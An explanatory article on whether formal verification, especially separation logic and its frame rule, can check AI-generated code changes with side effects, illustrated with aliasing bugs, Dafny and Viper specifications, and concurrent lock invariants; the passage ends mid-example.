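# Can formal verification of code with side effects scale to AI-generated software changes?

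## Why is a change to code with side effects hard to check?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. Computer scientists worked out the basic method in the 1960s. According to *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019), it did very well on programs that handle plain numbers and text but ran into trouble when data structures contained pointers. Much working software uses such data structures. AI systems now propose many of the changes to that software, and a person or a tool has to check them.

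### Side effects and aliasing

A side effect is anything a piece of code does besides returning a value, such as writing to memory, a file or a database. A function that only squares a number has no side effects, and it returns 25 every time it is called with 5. A function that withdraws money from a stored balance changes that balance, so the same call can return different results. In an example from the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, in the edition hosted by Source Academy, the balance starts at 25. The first call to withdraw 20 returns 5, and an identical second call returns −15. To predict the second result, a reader has to know about the first call, wherever in the program it happened.

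Shared state is data that more than one part of a program, or more than one program, can read or change. Much of it is in the heap, the memory where a program keeps data for longer than a single function call. Code accesses the heap through pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. In C, if a is a pointer, \*a is the value at the address a holds.

Two names or pointers can refer to the same memory location, which is called aliasing. In the textbook's example, a program has one joint bank account under two names, Peter's and Paul's. Anyone looking for the code that can change Paul's balance must also look for code that changes Peter's, but the name "Paul" doesn't indicate that the account is shared.

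Here is a function that moves an amount n from one account to another:

```
transfer(a, b, n):
    old_a = *a
    old_b = *b
    *a = old_a − n
    *b = old_b + n
```

Suppose a points to an account holding 100, b points to a separate account holding 50, and n is 30. The function leaves 70 in the first account and 80 in the second, so the total is still 150. Now suppose a and b point to the same account, holding 100. The function reads 100 twice, writes 70, and then overwrites the 70 with 130, which leaves the balance 30 too high.

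In September 2020 an attacker used this kind of bug to steal $8 million worth of cryptocurrency from bZx, a finance platform that runs on a blockchain. *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework* (Milo, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) traces the theft to four lines with the same structure as the ones above. Anyone who sent tokens to themselves ended up with more tokens. Swapping the second and third lines fixes the bug. The code then reads the second balance after the first write, so it reads 100, writes 70, reads 70 and writes 100. Two security companies had spent 19 person-weeks auditing the platform without noticing the bug, according to *Preventing an $8M attack on Ethereum's bZx deFI platform with property-based testing* (Milo, 2020).

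### What a proof covers

Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the standard way to state what a piece of code does. In today's notation, a Hoare triple has the form {P} C {Q}, where C is the code, the precondition P is a statement about the state before C runs, and the postcondition Q is a statement about the state afterwards. The triple means that if P holds at the start and C finishes, then Q holds at the end. Code that loops forever therefore satisfies every triple. Hoare pointed this out and thought it better to prove termination separately.

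An obvious first attempt at a specification for the transfer function is this, with A and B standing for whatever the two balances happen to be at the start:

{ \*a = A and \*b = B } transfer(a, b, n) { \*a = A − n and \*b = B + n }

The triple is false, although it looks right. If both pointers lead to the account holding 100, the precondition is true, with A and B both equal to 100, but the postcondition requires one memory location to contain 70 and 130 at once. Any attempt to prove the triple will fail on this case. Adding "a ≠ b" to the precondition fixes the problem. The triple is then true for every pair of separate accounts and every amount (leaving aside numbers too large for the machine to store), and each caller must never pass the same account for both pointers.

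A test runs the code on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Hoare described programmers of his day as trying a program on particular cases until they believed that it always worked, and most testing is still like this. With a thousand accounts there are a million ways to choose a and b, and the pointers coincide in only a thousand of them, so a single random test has a 0.1% chance of hitting the bad case. Ten thousand random tests would hit it about ten times. Random testing is therefore a serious alternative to proof for a bug of this kind, and Milo and colleagues did find the bZx fault with it. They needed a property that would reveal the bug without their having to think of self-transfers first. They checked that the sum of all balances stays the same after a call, apart from tokens created or destroyed, and their tool produced a self-transfer as the counterexample.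 Random testing becomes less effective as the bad case gets rarer, whereas a proof covers every state that satisfies the precondition.

Pointers make such proofs awkward because they break Hoare's rule for assignment, which is basic to his system. The rule works by substitution. To show that a statement holds after the program sets x to some value, one replaces x with that value in the statement and shows that the result held before. The assignment therefore doesn't affect a statement that never mentions x. But writing to \*a can falsify a statement about \*b that never mentions a. O'Hearn quotes an early paper on separation logic as saying that changing one memory cell may affect "many syntactically unrelated expressions", and Hoare lists pointers among the features that present "real difficulty".

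One can fix the problem by hand with conditions like a ≠ b, but a function that handles ten pointers needs 45 of them, one for each pair. If callers are to rely on what the function leaves unchanged, its specification must list all of that too, which in a bank means every other account. Separation logic, which O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others built on Hoare's system, removes most of this work. Its frame rule lets one conclude that everything outside the memory a piece of code needs stays unchanged.

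### Analysers and verifiers

Tools that examine source code without running it provide quite different levels of assurance. A verifier accepts code only when it has proved that the code meets a stated specification. An analyser reports likely bugs automatically, usually with no specification from the programmer, but if it reports none, that usually does not prove anything about the code.

A checker is sound if it never accepts code that violates the property it checks, given its assumptions. Soundness leads to false positives, which are warnings about bugs that cannot happen. For example, if both account pointers in a call to transfer come from a database lookup, a sound checker must reject the call unless it can establish that the pointers differ, even if a rule elsewhere in the bank guarantees that they do. An analyser designed to give fewer false warnings will accept the call, but it will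 occasionally miss a real bug, which the research literature calls a false negative.

Most tools in daily use miss some bugs by design. The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* reports knowing of no realistic whole-program analyser without deliberate gaps. A common gap concerns eval, a JavaScript command that runs a piece of text as code. Because the text could do anything, an analyser that considered every possibility would give users far too many warnings, so many analysers treat eval as doing nothing. Google's handbook on software engineering puts low false-positive rates first and says that almost all of the company's analysers look inside one function at a time. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* places more weight on missed bugs, especially in security, and describes analysers built at the company that follow data from one function into the next.

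### Why the changed lines are not enough

Programmers change a large codebase through diffs, also called pull requests. Each diff is one proposed change, which reviewers usually see as a list of removed and added lines. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. An engineer submits a diff, colleagues comment, and automated tests run. Once reviewers accept the diff, it "lands", meaning that it joins the main codebase.

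A code agent is an AI system that edits code, runs tools and submits diffs with little human help. Meta's code agent, RACER, takes a well-defined task such as removing dead code, makes the edit in an isolated environment, runs its checks, submits the diff, and tries again if the build or a test fails. Diffs per developer at Meta rose 51% in one year, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that rise to such AI assistance.

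A reviewer who reads only the diff can miss a bug that depends on code elsewhere. Suppose the bank's transfer function does its second read after its first write, which is the safe order. Elsewhere in the codebase, a monthly routine moves money from each customer's main account to their savings account, and for customers with only one account, it passes that account twice. This is harmless until an agent told to tidy the code moves the second read above the first write. The diff shifts one line and doesn't include the monthly routine. Every test that uses two separate accounts still passes, but at the end of the month, each customer with one account gains the amount of the transfer.

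Something similar happened on Linux in 2010. The memcpy function in glibc, the system's C library, copies bytes from one area of memory to another. According to its manual page, the two areas should not overlap, and programmers who need overlapping copies should use memmove instead. That July, the Linux distribution Fedora adopted a new version of memcpy designed to be faster on recent Intel processors. The new code met the specification, but on some machines it copied from the top of the area down, whereas the old code had copied from the bottom up.

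In September 2010, a user reported horrible noise from a music site (JCHuynh, 2010, *Strange sound on mp3 flash website*). The same Flash player had worked on the previous version of Fedora. Volunteers suspected the kernel, the sound driver and the audio libraries before one of them found, on 6 November, that Flash was calling memcpy on overlapping areas of memory. The source began 1,024 bytes above the destination and the copy was 1,280 bytes long, so the last 256 bytes of the destination were also the first 256 bytes of the source. The old memcpy worked upwards and read those bytes before overwriting them, but the new one worked downwards and overwrote them before reading them.

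People disagreed about who was at fault. The glibc maintainer blamed the callers, as did LWN's *Glibc change exposing bugs* (2010), though more mildly. In *memcpy acts randomly (and differently) with overlapping areas*, Linus Torvalds (2011) granted that overlapping copies were technically undefined but objected to breaking programs that had run for years. He admitted that he had once made the same mistake in the version-control program git. The edit met Hoare's standard, under which a subroutine can always be replaced by another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. But that guarantee covers only callers that meet the precondition, in this case that the memory areas don't overlap. Flash violated it, and reviewing the memcpy diff alone could not have revealed that. Fedora closed the report the following July with a revised glibc.

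In 2017 Facebook's engineers looked at fixes for several kinds of bug, including security flaws and crashes from null pointers (pointers that lead nowhere). For some kinds, more than half of the fixes were for bugs that involved more than one function. These figures cover only bugs that engineers chose to fix in selected categories, so the share among all bugs could be quite different. One null-pointer bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took 61 steps to explain, and the null value came from a function four calls down. A reviewer who looked only at the two lines where OpenSSL would crash could not have seen the problem.

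Code agents often break existing behaviour when they change code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on chains of up to 20 requests on real codebases. For every model, the most common kind of first failure was a regression, in which the agent did what the request asked but broke something else that used to work. Regressions made up 37% to 55% of first failures, depending on the model. In 1,111 of 1,251 cases, the broken tests covered behaviour that the agent had added for an earlier request, in a conversation it could no longer see. The percentages are rough because a language model assigned the causes, and they do not separate damage through shared state from other kinds.

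People do this too. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) defines a breaking change as one that violates backward compatibility and disrupts existing usage, and cites a finding that over 40% of changes to the public functions of Python packages are breaking. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no link between merged agent contributions and a higher risk of later defects. The two results on agents are compatible, since merged diffs are the ones developers decided to keep. If anything, they suggest that checking before the merge catches many of the defects, and that checking becomes scarce when agents write more.

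Whether formal verification can take over some of this checking depends first on whether a tool can check the change alone. Facebook's analyser Infer could take more than an hour to analyse a whole app, which its engineers considered too slow for commenting on a diff under review. In the memcpy case, checking the change alone would have been enough only if someone had already ensured that every caller followed the no-overlap rule.

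It also depends on what a passed check guarantees. The repaired triple for transfer permits an n larger than the balance, so a transfer function with a correct proof can still leave an account overdrawn. Milo and colleagues describe a costlier gap in Dexter, a currency exchange on the Tezos blockchain. The early version they examined already had a proof of functional correctness, but a trader could sell 14 tokens and then 16 for a total of 10 tez, the blockchain's currency, when a single sale of 30 would have paid 9. The proof missed this fault because it covered only individual calls, and the fault appeared only in sequences of calls.

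## How does the frame rule let a proof ignore the rest of the program?

The repaired triple for transfer covers only the two accounts in the call. A caller usually needs to know more, such as that a third customer's balance is still 5 afterwards. For programs without pointers, the rule of constancy provides such facts. If {P} C {Q} is true and C doesn't assign to any variable in the statement R, then {P and R} C {Q and R} is also true. For example, setting x to 4 doesn't affect y, so y = 3 can be added to both the precondition and the postcondition without a new proof.

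In the 2002 survey *Separation Logic: A Logic for Shared Mutable Data Structures*, Reynolds describes the rule of constancy as vital for scalability, because it lets one prove a command correct by considering only the variables it uses and add facts about other variables later. With pointers, however, the rule can lead to false conclusions. The command \*x = 4 writes 4 into the memory cell at address x. It assigns to no variable, since x holds the same address before and after, so the rule would let one add \*y = 3 to both the precondition and the postcondition. But if x and y are the same address, the cell contains 4 at the end, and the new postcondition is false.

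### Describing memory piece by piece

In separation logic, a formula describes a particular piece of the heap and accounts for every cell in it. Three kinds of formula do most of the work:

- emp means that the piece contains no cells.
- x ↦ v, read "x points to v", means that the piece consists of exactly one cell, at address x, and that this cell contains v.
- P \* Q, the separating conjunction, means that one can divide the piece into two parts with no cell in common, so that P is true of one part and Q is true of the other. (This star is unrelated to the star in front of a C pointer.)

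Repeating a statement with ordinary "and" adds nothing, but a ↦ 100 \* a ↦ 100 is false of every heap, because the cell at a cannot be in both parts of the heap. For the same reason, a ↦ 100 \* b ↦ 20 implies that a and b are different addresses. Stating that ten pointers are all different takes 45 inequalities in Hoare's logic but only nine stars in separation logic.

### The rule and why it is sound

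O'Hearn proposed the frame rule to replace the rule of constancy:

```
from       {P} C {Q}
infer      {P * R} C {Q * R}
provided   C assigns to no variable that occurs in R
```

R is the frame, the part of memory that C doesn't use. The name alludes to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which O'Hearn describes as the problem of stating what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

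The condition on variables is necessary because the star separates memory cells but not variables. The first line of transfer, old_a = \*a, assigns to the variable old_a. If R were c ↦ old_a, that line could make R false without accessing the cell at c. A footnote in O'Hearn's article mentions a version of the star that also separates variables, which makes the condition unnecessary.

The frame rule also relies on a stricter reading of triples than Hoare's. In separation logic, {P} C {Q} is true only if C, when started in memory satisfying P, touches no cells outside that memory except those it allocates itself. Without this requirement, {emp} \*c = 7 {emp} could be true, and the frame rule would then give {c ↦ 5} \*c = 7 {c ↦ 5}, which is false because the cell at c holds 7 after the write. Separation logic rejects the first triple because writing to c with no memory available is a fault.

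A piece of code's footprint is the set of memory cells it uses. A precondition must cover every footprint cell that exists before the code runs, and ideally no others. Raza and Gardner proved in *Footprints in Local Reasoning* that a complete specification of a function that behaves locally needs only its footprints.

Reynolds gives a short argument for why the frame rule is sound. A heap that satisfies P \* R can be divided into a part h₀ where P is true and a part h₁ where R is true. Because {P} C {Q} is true, C can run on h₀ alone without a fault. When C runs on the whole heap, it does the same things to h₀ and leaves h₁ unchanged. Q is then true of what C made of h₀, and R is still true of h₁, since C changed neither the cells in h₁ nor the variables in R.

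The argument assumes that extra memory doesn't change how C behaves, which depends on the programming language. The argument would fail in a language with a command that counts the cells in use, because the count would be higher with h₁ present.

### Proving transfer

Each basic command has a specification that mentions a single cell. O'Hearn calls these the small axioms, and transfer needs two of them:

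```
write:   { x ↦ − }   *x = v   { x ↦ v }
read:    { x ↦ v }   y = *x   { x ↦ v and y = v }
```

The dash means that the cell may contain anything. Here is the proof for accounts holding 100 and 20 and a transfer of 30, with a statement about memory between each pair of commands:

```
{ a ↦ 100 * b ↦ 20 }
    old_a = *a
{ a ↦ 100 * b ↦ 20,  and old_a = 100 }
    old_b = *b
{ a ↦ 100 * b ↦ 20,  and old_a = 100, old_b = 20 }
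    *a = old_a − 30
{ a ↦ 70 * b ↦ 20,   and old_a = 100, old_b = 20 }
    *b = old_b + 30
{ a ↦ 70 * b ↦ 50 }
```

Every step combines a small axiom with the frame rule. In the third step, the write axiom shows that the cell at a goes from 100 to 70. The axiom doesn't mention b, so b ↦ 20 is the frame, and it carries over. In Hoare's logic this is the step that fails, because the write to \*a might have changed \*b. The same proof works with letters in place of the numbers, which gives the general specification:

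{ a ↦ A \* b ↦ B } transfer(a, b, n) { a ↦ A − n \* b ↦ B + n }

Now suppose the caller also has a third account, c, holding 5. Applying the frame rule to the whole function gives

{ a ↦ 100 \* b ↦ 20 \* c ↦ 5 } transfer(a, b, 30) { a ↦ 70 \* b ↦ 50 \* c ↦ 5 }

and nobody has to look inside transfer again. The frame could just as well describe a million other accounts, or a data structure that someone adds to the program years later.

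If a call passes the same account twice, the caller must prove a ↦ A \* a ↦ B for some A and B. No heap satisfies that formula, and a caller who has only a ↦ 100 cannot derive it, so a verifier rejects the call, which is where the mistake is. The programmer does not have to write a ≠ b for the verifier to catch this.

### Structures of any size

A program often cannot know in advance how many cells it will use, so specifications need formulas for structures of any size. In a linked list, each node has two adjacent cells, one holding a value and the other holding the address of the next node. The last node holds nil, which is not an address. If x ↦ v, y stands for a node at x with value v and next address y, a recursive predicate can describe the whole list:

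```
list(x)  means   either   x = nil and emp
                 or       x ↦ v, y * list(y), for some v and y
```

Suppose the node at address 10 holds 7 and the address 42, and the node at address 42 holds 8 and nil. Then list(10) is true of those four cells. If the second node pointed back to the first, list(10) would be false, because a cell can belong to only one side of a star. The definition therefore needs no separate condition to rule out cycles.

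To prove that code correctly deletes the first node, one replaces list(x) by its definition, reads the address of the next node, and frees the two cells at x:

```
{ x ↦ v, y * list(y) }
    next = *(x + 1)
{ x ↦ v, next * list(next) }
    free(x)
{ list(next) }
```

The command `free` turns `x ↦ v, next` into `emp`, and `list(next)` is the frame. The proof is the same however long the rest of the list is.

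Reynolds compares this with the older style of proof, using a program that reverses a list in place. Midway through, the program has two lists: i, the part still to reverse, and j, the part already reversed. Without the star, the proof needs a separate clause to state that no node is reachable from both. If the program must also leave a third list x unchanged, another clause has to rule out shared nodes between x and each of the other two. With the star, these conditions become list(i) \* list(j) \* list(x), and the frame rule lets the proof omit list(x).

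The frame rule also helps verify recursive functions. In O'Hearn's example, the function deletetree has precondition tree(r) and postcondition emp, and it deletes the left subtree, then the right subtree, then the root. During the first recursive call, the frame consists of the root and the right subtree. O'Hearn notes that without the frame rule, one could not verify the function unless its specification also described what it leaves unchanged.

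The method is less convenient when parts of a structure share nodes. Reynolds considers a function that copies a tree one half at a time. The function still works when the halves share nodes, but the obvious specification is too weak to prove this. No star separates overlapping halves, so the frame rule doesn't apply, and the specification allows that copying the first half might alter nodes the second half also uses. Reynolds repairs the proof with a stronger specification, under which everything true of the original memory stays true. Programmers who want such proofs must therefore again think about what else could point to the same data.

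### When a function changes

In modular verification, the verifier checks each function against its own specification, using only the specifications of the functions it calls. Suppose 200 functions call transfer. Their proofs depend on transfer's specification, not on its code. If someone rewrites transfer and the new code still meets the old specification, all 200 proofs remain valid, and the verifier only has to redo the proof of transfer itself.

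*A Logical Analysis of Framing for Specifications with Pure Method Calls* (Banerjee, Naumann and Nikouei, 2018) illustrates how much freedom a specification can leave the implementation, using an object with a method set, which stores a number, and a method get, which returns it. The specification requires only that get return v after a call to set(v). An implementation may store v itself, or it may store v − 7 and have get add the 7 back. Correct client code will work with either.

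In the earlier bank example, the monthly routine passes one account to transfer twice, which was harmless until a code agent moved the second read in transfer above the first write. If the specification of transfer covers only separate accounts, a verifier rejects the monthly routine as soon as someone writes it, before the agent's edit. If the bank wants to allow self-transfers, it can add a second triple, {a ↦ A} transfer(a, a, n) {a ↦ A}. The original function satisfies this triple, but the agent's version leaves A + n in the account, so the verifier rejects the diff after checking only transfer.

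This works only if someone verifies the callers too. The no-overlap rule in memcpy's manual page amounts to separation logic's star between the source and destination areas. Flash's call to memcpy would have failed that check.

Some edits require changing the specification. If the new precondition is weaker or the new postcondition is stronger, callers are unaffected, because the old specification follows from the new one. An edit creates more work when it makes a function require more than it did before. Suppose an agent changes transfer so that it also increments a global count of transactions. The count is now part of the footprint, so the old triple is false, and the new precondition has to include count ↦ k. Every caller must then have that cell available, and so must the callers of those callers.

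Keeping a module's internal data out of the specifications its users rely on avoids this chain of changes. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) developed proof rules for hiding data in this way, and they warn that losing modularity "would doom any aspiration to scalable specification and reasoning". Pointers complicate hiding because it is hard to know that no pointer from outside the module leads into its data.

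Callers can also depend on things that the specification leaves out, such as running time. A new body that takes an hour to run can still meet the old triple.

### Other ways to state what may change

Several verifiers get the same effect without the star. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has modifies clauses, which list the objects that a method may change:

```
method Transfer(a: Account, b: Account, n: int)
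  requires a != b
  modifies a, b
  ensures a.balance == old(a.balance) - n
  ensures b.balance == old(b.balance) + n
```

Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference* defines a method's frame as the listed objects plus any that the method allocates. "Frame" here means the part that may change, whereas in the frame rule it means the part that stays the same. The programmer has to write a != b by hand. This takes little work for two accounts, but for a method that changes a linked list, the programmer cannot list every node individually because the number of nodes is unknown.

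Dynamic frames solve that problem with a ghost variable, which exists only for the proof and holds the set of objects making up a structure. Dafny's draft reference manual (2022) recommends calling it Repr and pairing it with a predicate Valid(), which is true when the structure is properly formed. In the manual's list example, each node's Repr contains the node and all its successors. The programmer must keep these sets up to date. For instance, inserting a node in the middle of the list requires adding it to the Repr of every earlier node. The programmer must also specify which structures must not overlap.

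Dafny can write some of this automatically. According to the course notes *Software Specification*, its autocontracts option inserts standard conditions, such as the requirement that an object's Repr include the Repr of each component.

In return, the specifications stay within first-order logic, which suits SMT solvers, programs that automatically check formulas about numbers, sets and similar data. The sets of objects may also overlap, so shared structures need no special treatment. Banerjee and colleagues regard separation logic as elegant and effective for this kind of reasoning, but note that its formulas go beyond first-order logic.

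Viper, a verification system from ETH Zurich, uses implicit dynamic frames. The programmer writes permissions into the specification, and the verifier works out from them what may change:

```
method transfer(a: Ref, b: Ref, n: Int)
  requires acc(a.balance) && acc(b.balance)
  ensures  acc(a.balance) && acc(b.balance)
  ensures  a.balance == old(a.balance) - n
  ensures  b.balance == old(b.balance) + n
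```

Here acc(a.balance) is permission to read and write a's balance, and && between two permissions behaves like the star. At a call, Viper checks the precondition and removes its permissions from the caller (exhale), then adds the permissions in the postcondition (inhale). As under the frame rule, facts about a location still hold after the call if the caller did not hand over its permission to that location. A call with a and b equal fails to verify because it would need two full permissions to one location.

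Permissions can also be fractions, so several parts of a program, including threads, can read a location that none of them can write to. The programmer must state permissions in the specifications of methods and loops, and usually must tell Viper when to replace a recursive predicate with its definition.

Viper is mostly a back end for tools that translate Python, Go or Rust into its language, and users must trust the translation. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers* (Ling, Dardinier and colleagues, 2026) shows how a plausible translation can go wrong. In its example, a method takes three references, which may all refer to the same object, each with a small read permission. The translation turns each small permission into one half. Three halves exceed a full permission, so the verifier concludes that the references cannot all be equal and accepts code that fails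 when they are. Ling and colleagues trace several previously reported soundness bugs in the verifiers Prusti, Nagini and VerCors to violations of their conditions for a sound translation.

In Rust, the compiler enforces much of this separation before any verifier runs. Each value has one owner, and code can borrow it through either a single mutable reference or any number of read-only ones. If transfer takes two mutable references, a call that passes the same account twice does not compile. Verus, a verifier for Rust, relies on this guarantee, so specifications for ordinary references need neither the condition a ≠ b nor a list of what stays the same.

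The drawback is that the programmer has to write code that the compiler accepts. Rust rejects transfer(&mut v[i], &mut v[j], n), where v is an array of balances, even if i and j always differ, because the compiler doesn't compare the indices. The programmer has to split the array first or call a library function that checks the indices while the program runs. Doubly linked lists are also awkward to write in Rust because two pointers lead to most nodes. Programmers often write them with raw pointers, which the ownership rules don't cover. For such code, Verus uses ghost permissions that closely resemble x ↦ v.

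### What automatic provers cannot decide

At every call, a verifier must show that the facts it has established about memory imply the function's precondition. No algorithm can do this in every case. *FO-Complete Program Verification for Heap Logics* (Murali, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that current automatic methods are incomplete for every expressive logic of this kind, meaning they will never prove some true implications, even with unlimited time.

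No algorithm can prove every true statement in separation logic, partly because the logic normally considers only finite heaps. A linked list in a finite heap can record each step of any program run that halts. Separation logic can therefore state that no list records a halting run of a given program, which is true exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that proved every true statement would confirm this for every program that runs forever, which is impossible. Some simpler heap logics avoid the problem, but they are often too restricted to express much.

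Incompleteness also causes trouble with quite ordinary code. Let lseg(x, y) describe a chain of cells leading from x to y. It is true if x = y and there are no cells, or if x and y differ, x points to some u, and separately lseg(u, y) is true. Elad, Murali and Shoham (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, consider this implication:

lseg(a, c) \* c ↦ b \* b ↦ nil implies lseg(a, b) \* b ↦ nil

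If a chain leads from a to c, and c points to a separate cell b, then a chain leads from a to b. Code that appends to the end of a list needs facts like this. The usual automatic technique is unfolding and folding, which replaces predicates with their definitions and definitions with their predicates. No number of these steps can prove this implication, because unfolding removes cells from the left end of the chain and the new cell is at the right end.

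Elad and colleagues explain the failure in terms of infinite heaps. In an endless chain that starts at a and never reaches c, every cell can be labelled "leads to c" without contradicting the definition, since each label is justified by the label on the next cell. In such a heap, lseg(a, c) counts as true, but lseg(a, b) need not be. Real heaps are finite, so this never happens, but folding and unfolding cannot rule it out. It can be ruled out with a proof by induction, which starts with the empty chain and adds one cell at a time.

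These failures make a verifier reject correct code but never accept wrong code. A rejected diff from a code agent may therefore contain a bug, or it may be correct but lack a lemma, an intermediate fact that someone has to state and prove. Elad and colleagues observe that users often find it hard to tell which. They built a prototype that searches for misleading infinite heaps and tested it on more than 700 implications. Among the implications that folding and unfolding could not settle, it found such a heap for up to 92%. These heaps point to where the proof needs induction.

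Murali and colleagues instead designed two new logics with a weaker guarantee. Their method will eventually prove any condition that holds even if we allow deceptive labels like those on the endless chain. To get this guarantee, they gave up some of separation logic's flexibility, and each formula in the new logics picks out at most one piece of a given heap. They found both logics expressive enough for detailed specifications of common data structures, and verification was efficient on their test programs. The implication about appending a cell still needs a lemma, which the user has to supply in current tools.

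## Does the method cover threads, files, databases and networks?

The frame rule assumes that nothing else changes memory while a piece of code runs. A bank's server breaks this assumption because it handles many transfers at once, each in its own thread. Threads are sequences of instructions that run side by side and can share memory. Suppose b holds 20, and one thread moves 30 from a to b while another moves 10 from c to b. If both threads read b before either writes to it, one will write 50 and the other 30. The later write replaces the earlier one, so b ends up holding 30 or 50 instead of 60.

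Each transfer accesses memory four times, so two transfers can interleave in 70 ways and three in 34,650. Each run of a test covers only one of these orders, and the programmer usually can't choose which.

### Threads with separate footprints

Dijkstra advised in the 1960s that concurrent processes should behave independently except at rare moments of synchronisation. Hoare and Per Brinch Hansen later designed restrictions that a compiler could enforce to stop processes from interfering with each other's variables, as O'Hearn recounts in *Resources, Concurrency, and Local Reasoning* (2004). Those checks compare names, so they cannot rule out interference once a program has pointers and aliasing. O'Hearn gives this limitation as a main reason for a new approach.

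O'Hearn's concurrent separation logic uses the star instead. Its basic rule covers two threads, written C₁ ‖ C₂, that run in parallel:

```
from       {P₁} C₁ {Q₁}   and   {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}
infer      {P₁ * P₂} C₁ ‖ C₂ {Q₁ * Q₂}
provided   neither thread assigns to a variable that the other
           thread or its triple uses
```

If one thread moves 30 from a to b and the other moves 10 from c to d, their preconditions describe four separate cells. Two ordinary single-thread proofs then cover all 70 interleavings. If the second thread deposits into b instead, both preconditions include the cell at b. No heap satisfies the separating conjunction of the two preconditions, so no caller can start the two threads under this rule.

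### Lock invariants

Threads that do need the same accounts usually take turns by using a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. In concurrent separation logic, each lock has an invariant, a formula describing the memory that the lock protects. A thread receives that memory when it acquires the lock. When it releases the lock, it must give the memory back, and the invariant must be true again.

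Let m be a lock for accounts a and b, which start at 100 and 20. The invariant is that the two balances sum to 120:

for some A and B, a ↦ A \* b ↦ B, and A + B = 120

Here is the proof for a transfer of 30:

```
{ emp }
    acquire(m)
{ a ↦ A * b ↦ B,  and A + B = 120 }
    old_a = *a
    old_b = *b
    *a = old_a − 30
    *b = old_b + 30
{ a ↦ A − 30 * b ↦ B + 30,  and A + B = 120 }
    release(m)
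{ emp }
```

The release is allowed because (A − 30) + (B + 30) is still 120. The invariant is false between the two writes, but this is harmless because no other thread can access either account then.

Now suppose a code agent, told to reduce the time threads spend waiting, releases the lock after the first write and acquires it again before the second:

```
{ a ↦ A * b ↦ B,  and A + B = 120, old_a = A, old_b = B }
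    *a = old_a − 30
{ a ↦ A − 30 * b ↦ B,  and (A − 30) + B = 90 }
    release(m)          rejected: the invariant requires 120
```

With the starting balances, the accounts hold 70 and 20 at this point, so a thread that added them up would get 90 instead of 120. The edit also has a second fault. After the transferring thread reacquires the lock, it can assume only that the balances sum to 120, and old_b may be out of date. Writing old_b + 30 could then erase another thread's deposit. Single-threaded tests would miss both faults, but the verifier rejects the edit after checking transfer alone.

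It also rejects code that accesses a or b without the lock, since such code has no permission for the cells. Facebook's analyser RacerD looks for such mistakes without specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, found bugs this way in xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system, while AI agents were writing a proof of it. One bug was in a function that cleaned up after a finished process. The function changed the field recording the process's parent while holding the wrong lock. The proof stopped at that write because the field was part of a different lock's invariant.

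A subtler bug involved the serial console. Two parts of the kernel, the core of the operating system, sent characters to the same output queue without coordinating, and the queue could overflow. The agents had proved each part correct separately, but the proofs could not be combined because each assigned the queue to its own invariant, and the queue cannot belong to two invariants at once.

Lock invariants made the logic hard to justify. MPI-SWS's *Concurrency & Local Reasoning* quotes O'Hearn as saying that in January 2002 he "had no model and was scared about soundness". Reynolds then showed that a vague invariant leads to contradictions. If the invariant is true of every heap, a thread that owns one cell can acquire and release the lock and either leave the cell behind or keep it. One can therefore prove both that the thread ends up owning nothing and that it still owns the cell. Hoare's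 conjunction rule combines these two postconditions into a single one that is false.

*Precision and the Conjunction Rule in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2011) proves that the problem can be fixed either by dropping the conjunction rule or by requiring precise invariants, which pick out at most one piece of any heap. The invariant for m is precise because it names its two cells.

The rules do not prevent deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever. If each account has its own lock, a transfer from a to b can hold a's lock and wait for b's, while a transfer from b to a holds b's lock and waits for a's. The xv6 proof addresses this by ranking the locks. The specification of acquire requires the new lock to rank above every lock the same processor core already holds. But the final theorem about xv6 doesn't guarantee freedom from deadlock, because it covers only what the system must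 never do.

### Sharing without simple locks

If many threads only read a cell, such as one holding an exchange rate, a lock makes them wait for no reason. Fractional permissions, as in Viper, let them share it. In the notation of separation logic, one can split full ownership of a cell and later recombine it:

```
a ↦ 100   is equivalent to   a ↦(½) 100 * a ↦(½) 100
```

A thread needs the whole permission to write, so a thread that holds half of it can rely on the value staying the same. The chart *CSL Family Tree* dates this kind of permission accounting in separation logic to a 2005 paper by Richard Bornat and others.

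Lock invariants can also leave a specification too weak to rule out a function that does nothing useful. The locked transfer has the specification {emp} transfer {emp}, which doesn't describe the balances afterwards. It can't guarantee that a holds 70, because another thread may have moved money since the lock was released. A function that acquires the lock and releases it without moving any money therefore meets the same specification.

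In the textbook version of this problem, two threads each take a lock and add 1 to a counter x, which starts at 0 and should end at 2. A 2015 talk abstract from ECOOP, a programming-languages conference, notes that the obvious invariant, that x contains some number n ≥ 0, is too weak to prove this. Ghost state, which exists only in the proof like the ghost variables in Dafny, solves this. Let y and z record what each thread has added, and let the invariant be that x contains y + z. The first thread owns half of y, and the invariant owns the other half. Changing y requires both halves, so only the first thread can change it, and only while it holds the lock. It adds 1 to x and to y, releases the lock, and keeps its half of y, which shows that y = 1. The second thread does the same with z. When both have finished, the invariant gives x = 1 + 1 = 2.

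Susan Owicki and David Gries used extra variables like these in the 1970s, but their method needed a new variable and a new invariant for every additional thread. Iris, a framework for concurrent separation logic first released in 2015, lets users define their own forms of ghost state, such as a total and any number of contributions that must add up to it. The xv6 proof uses this form for file link counts. Each directory entry owns one unit of its file's link count, and removing the entry gives back that unit, which proves that the count cannot drop below zero. For transfer, the ghost state could be a list of completed transfers that only grows. The function would return proof that its own transfer is on the list, which the empty version couldn't do.

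Some memory has no lock at all. A lock is itself a memory cell that several threads write to at once, and its correctness also needs a proof. In Iris, a thread can open an atomic invariant for a single indivisible instruction, and the invariant must be true again when that instruction ends. For a lock cell at address l that protects memory described by I, Kaashoek and Zeldovich give this invariant in simplified form:

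```
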